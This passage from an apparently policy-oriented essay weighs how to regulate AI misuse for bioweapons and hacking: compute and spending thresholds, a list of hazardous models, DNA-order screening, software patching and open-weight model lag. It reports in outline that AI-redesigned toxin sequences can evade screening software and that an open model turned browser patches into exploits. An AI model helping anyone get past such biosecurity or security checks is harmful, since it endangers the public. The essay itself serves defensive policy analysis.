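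Auditors could check a more detailed definition. Under a plan in Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each company would log how long each computing job ran and what it was for. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be a lot of work just to decide whom to regulate. A threshold on a company's total AI spending would take far less work, though it might also cover a carmaker with an expensive self-driving programme.

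A spending threshold would miss systems that cost little to build or run. A university can build a design tool for a tiny fraction of any plausible threshold, and an attacker with a free model spends only a dollar or two an hour on a graphics card. Alibaba, which makes that free model, would probably count as a large spender, but the rule would affect only its future models.

### Possession of something hazardous

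American rules on dangerous pathogens have no financial criteria. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes a list of about 60 viruses, bacteria and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. With a few exceptions, anyone who wants to hold, use or transfer one must register, pass a security check and accept inspections. A small university laboratory has the same basic duties as a drug company with billions in sales. For toxins, the need to register depends on the amount. For example, a researcher can keep up to one milligram of botulinum toxin without registering.

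A similar list of hazardous AI models could cover a tiny design tool as easily as a frontier model. Of the four triggers, it is also the only one that could apply to the attacker as well as the developer. But such a list would be hard to enforce because of how software differs from a pathogen.

Inspectors can't count the copies of a model file that thousands of people have downloaded the way they can count vials in a freezer, and each copy works as well as the original. Someone can also retrain a listed model slightly, which changes its weights without making it safer. Officials would then have to test the new version to decide whether it belonged on the list.

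The list would have to be public for people to obey it, but publishing it might help attackers find the tools. The Global Risk Index apparently tried to avoid this by not naming its finalists. Most of the Index's Red tools are already fully open source, so a rule on possessing them would make many ordinary biologists offenders unless they registered, and attackers could keep their copies secret.

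American law treats a pathogen differently from information about it. Unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus is a serious crime, but anyone can download its genome sequence from a public database. Model weights are information too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether they count as speech under the American constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they do. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

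A possession rule could still work while few copies exist. Perhaps a dozen organisations hold the weights of an unreleased frontier model or the software that made the experimental worm effective. They could register, protect the files from theft and check who receives them, much as laboratories do with anthrax. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can work at the right chokepoints but can't restore a developer's control once a model's weights are published.

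### Screening DNA orders and repairing software

Governments can also make an attack harder without deciding which AI developers to regulate. Someone who designs a virus on a computer needs physical DNA to make it, and usually orders the DNA from a company. The company can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used a frontier chatbot, a university's free tool or no AI.

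In the earlier invented example, an attacker had a 1.8% chance of completing the design, succeeding in the laboratory and obtaining the materials. If screening halved the chance of obtaining the materials, the overall chance would fall to 0.9%. A chatbot would then have to double the attacker's chance of success in the laboratory to bring the overall chance back to 1.8%.

Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but the checks have gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36. The American government announced that year that federally funded scientists would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but such a rule doesn't cover buyers with private money.

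AI design tools can weaken screening by altering a toxin's sequence until it no longer resembles the original. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. Screening also can't stop someone who grows a natural pathogen or makes a chemical weapon.

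For hacking and worms, the equivalent defence is repairing software, which removes a flaw for every attacker at once. But publishing a repair can help attackers who act before users install it. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can read a repair before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a free model, GLM 5.3, turned such repairs into attacks that needed only one click from the victim and worked on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

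That makes slow repairs riskier than they used to be, and the people who make them have limited time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a surge of critical flaws in October 2026 strained security teams. Lambert takes the rush to fix them as a sign that the system is working. This is a fair reading as long as the flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them, which isn't guaranteed.

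### How much time frontier rules can buy

Frontier rules can't stop an attacker from using a free model, but they can help defenders learn what free models will soon be able to do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag in hacking was longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests and date from different months, so the real difference between the lags may be smaller.

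Suppose a developer discovers in January that its new model can break into a common type of server. If the developer has to test for this and report it, the makers of the server software can start working on the problem at once. If free models stay as far behind as they are now, one might have the same ability by July or August. Without a duty to test or report, defenders might not learn of the problem until criminals did.

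Six months is long enough to repair a web browser, but far too short to replace old control equipment in every power station. People also may not use the time they have. Seven months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, its public list showed repairs for very few of the flaws in free software. This suggests the shortage of people to do the repairs limits the benefit more than the shortage of warning.

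The lag helps only when an ability appears in a supervised frontier model first. A university could release a new biological design tool that is already the most capable of its kind, so no one could have studied a stronger version beforehand. Frontier rules therefore give people more time to prepare for hacking than for specialised biological tools, where DNA screening and other permanent defences matter more.

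### The cost to harmless research

The usual objection to covering smaller models and developers is that nearly all of them are harmless. When Anthropic's draft bill set its threshold at 10^25 operations, the investor David Sacks complained that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. His prediction depends on the threshold staying fixed while training gets cheaper, and lawmakers could keep the threshold up to date by reviewing it regularly.

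The objection is stronger for the tools that universities build. Suppose regulators test 10,000 small models, of which ten are dangerous, and the test catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The test would flag about 210 models, about 200 of them harmless. Each false alarm might delay work on a vaccine or lead a small team not to share its software.

The rules on pathogens give some idea of the cost. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that research on anthrax and Ebola cost two to five times as much per published paper after the United States tightened those rules in 2001 and 2002. Funding also rose sharply in those years, which can raise the cost per paper too, so the rules probably don't explain the whole increase.

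Those burdens might be acceptable for anthrax, which few laboratories need, but they would be very hard to justify for every model that predicts the shape of a protein. A lighter requirement, such as a short form for developers who train models on data from dangerous human viruses, would be easier to defend. Regulators could then reserve thorough tests and controlled access for the few tools that looked hazardous. A developer could lie on the form, but most academics have no reason to, and the government would learn about tools it now has to search for, even if the register were incomplete.
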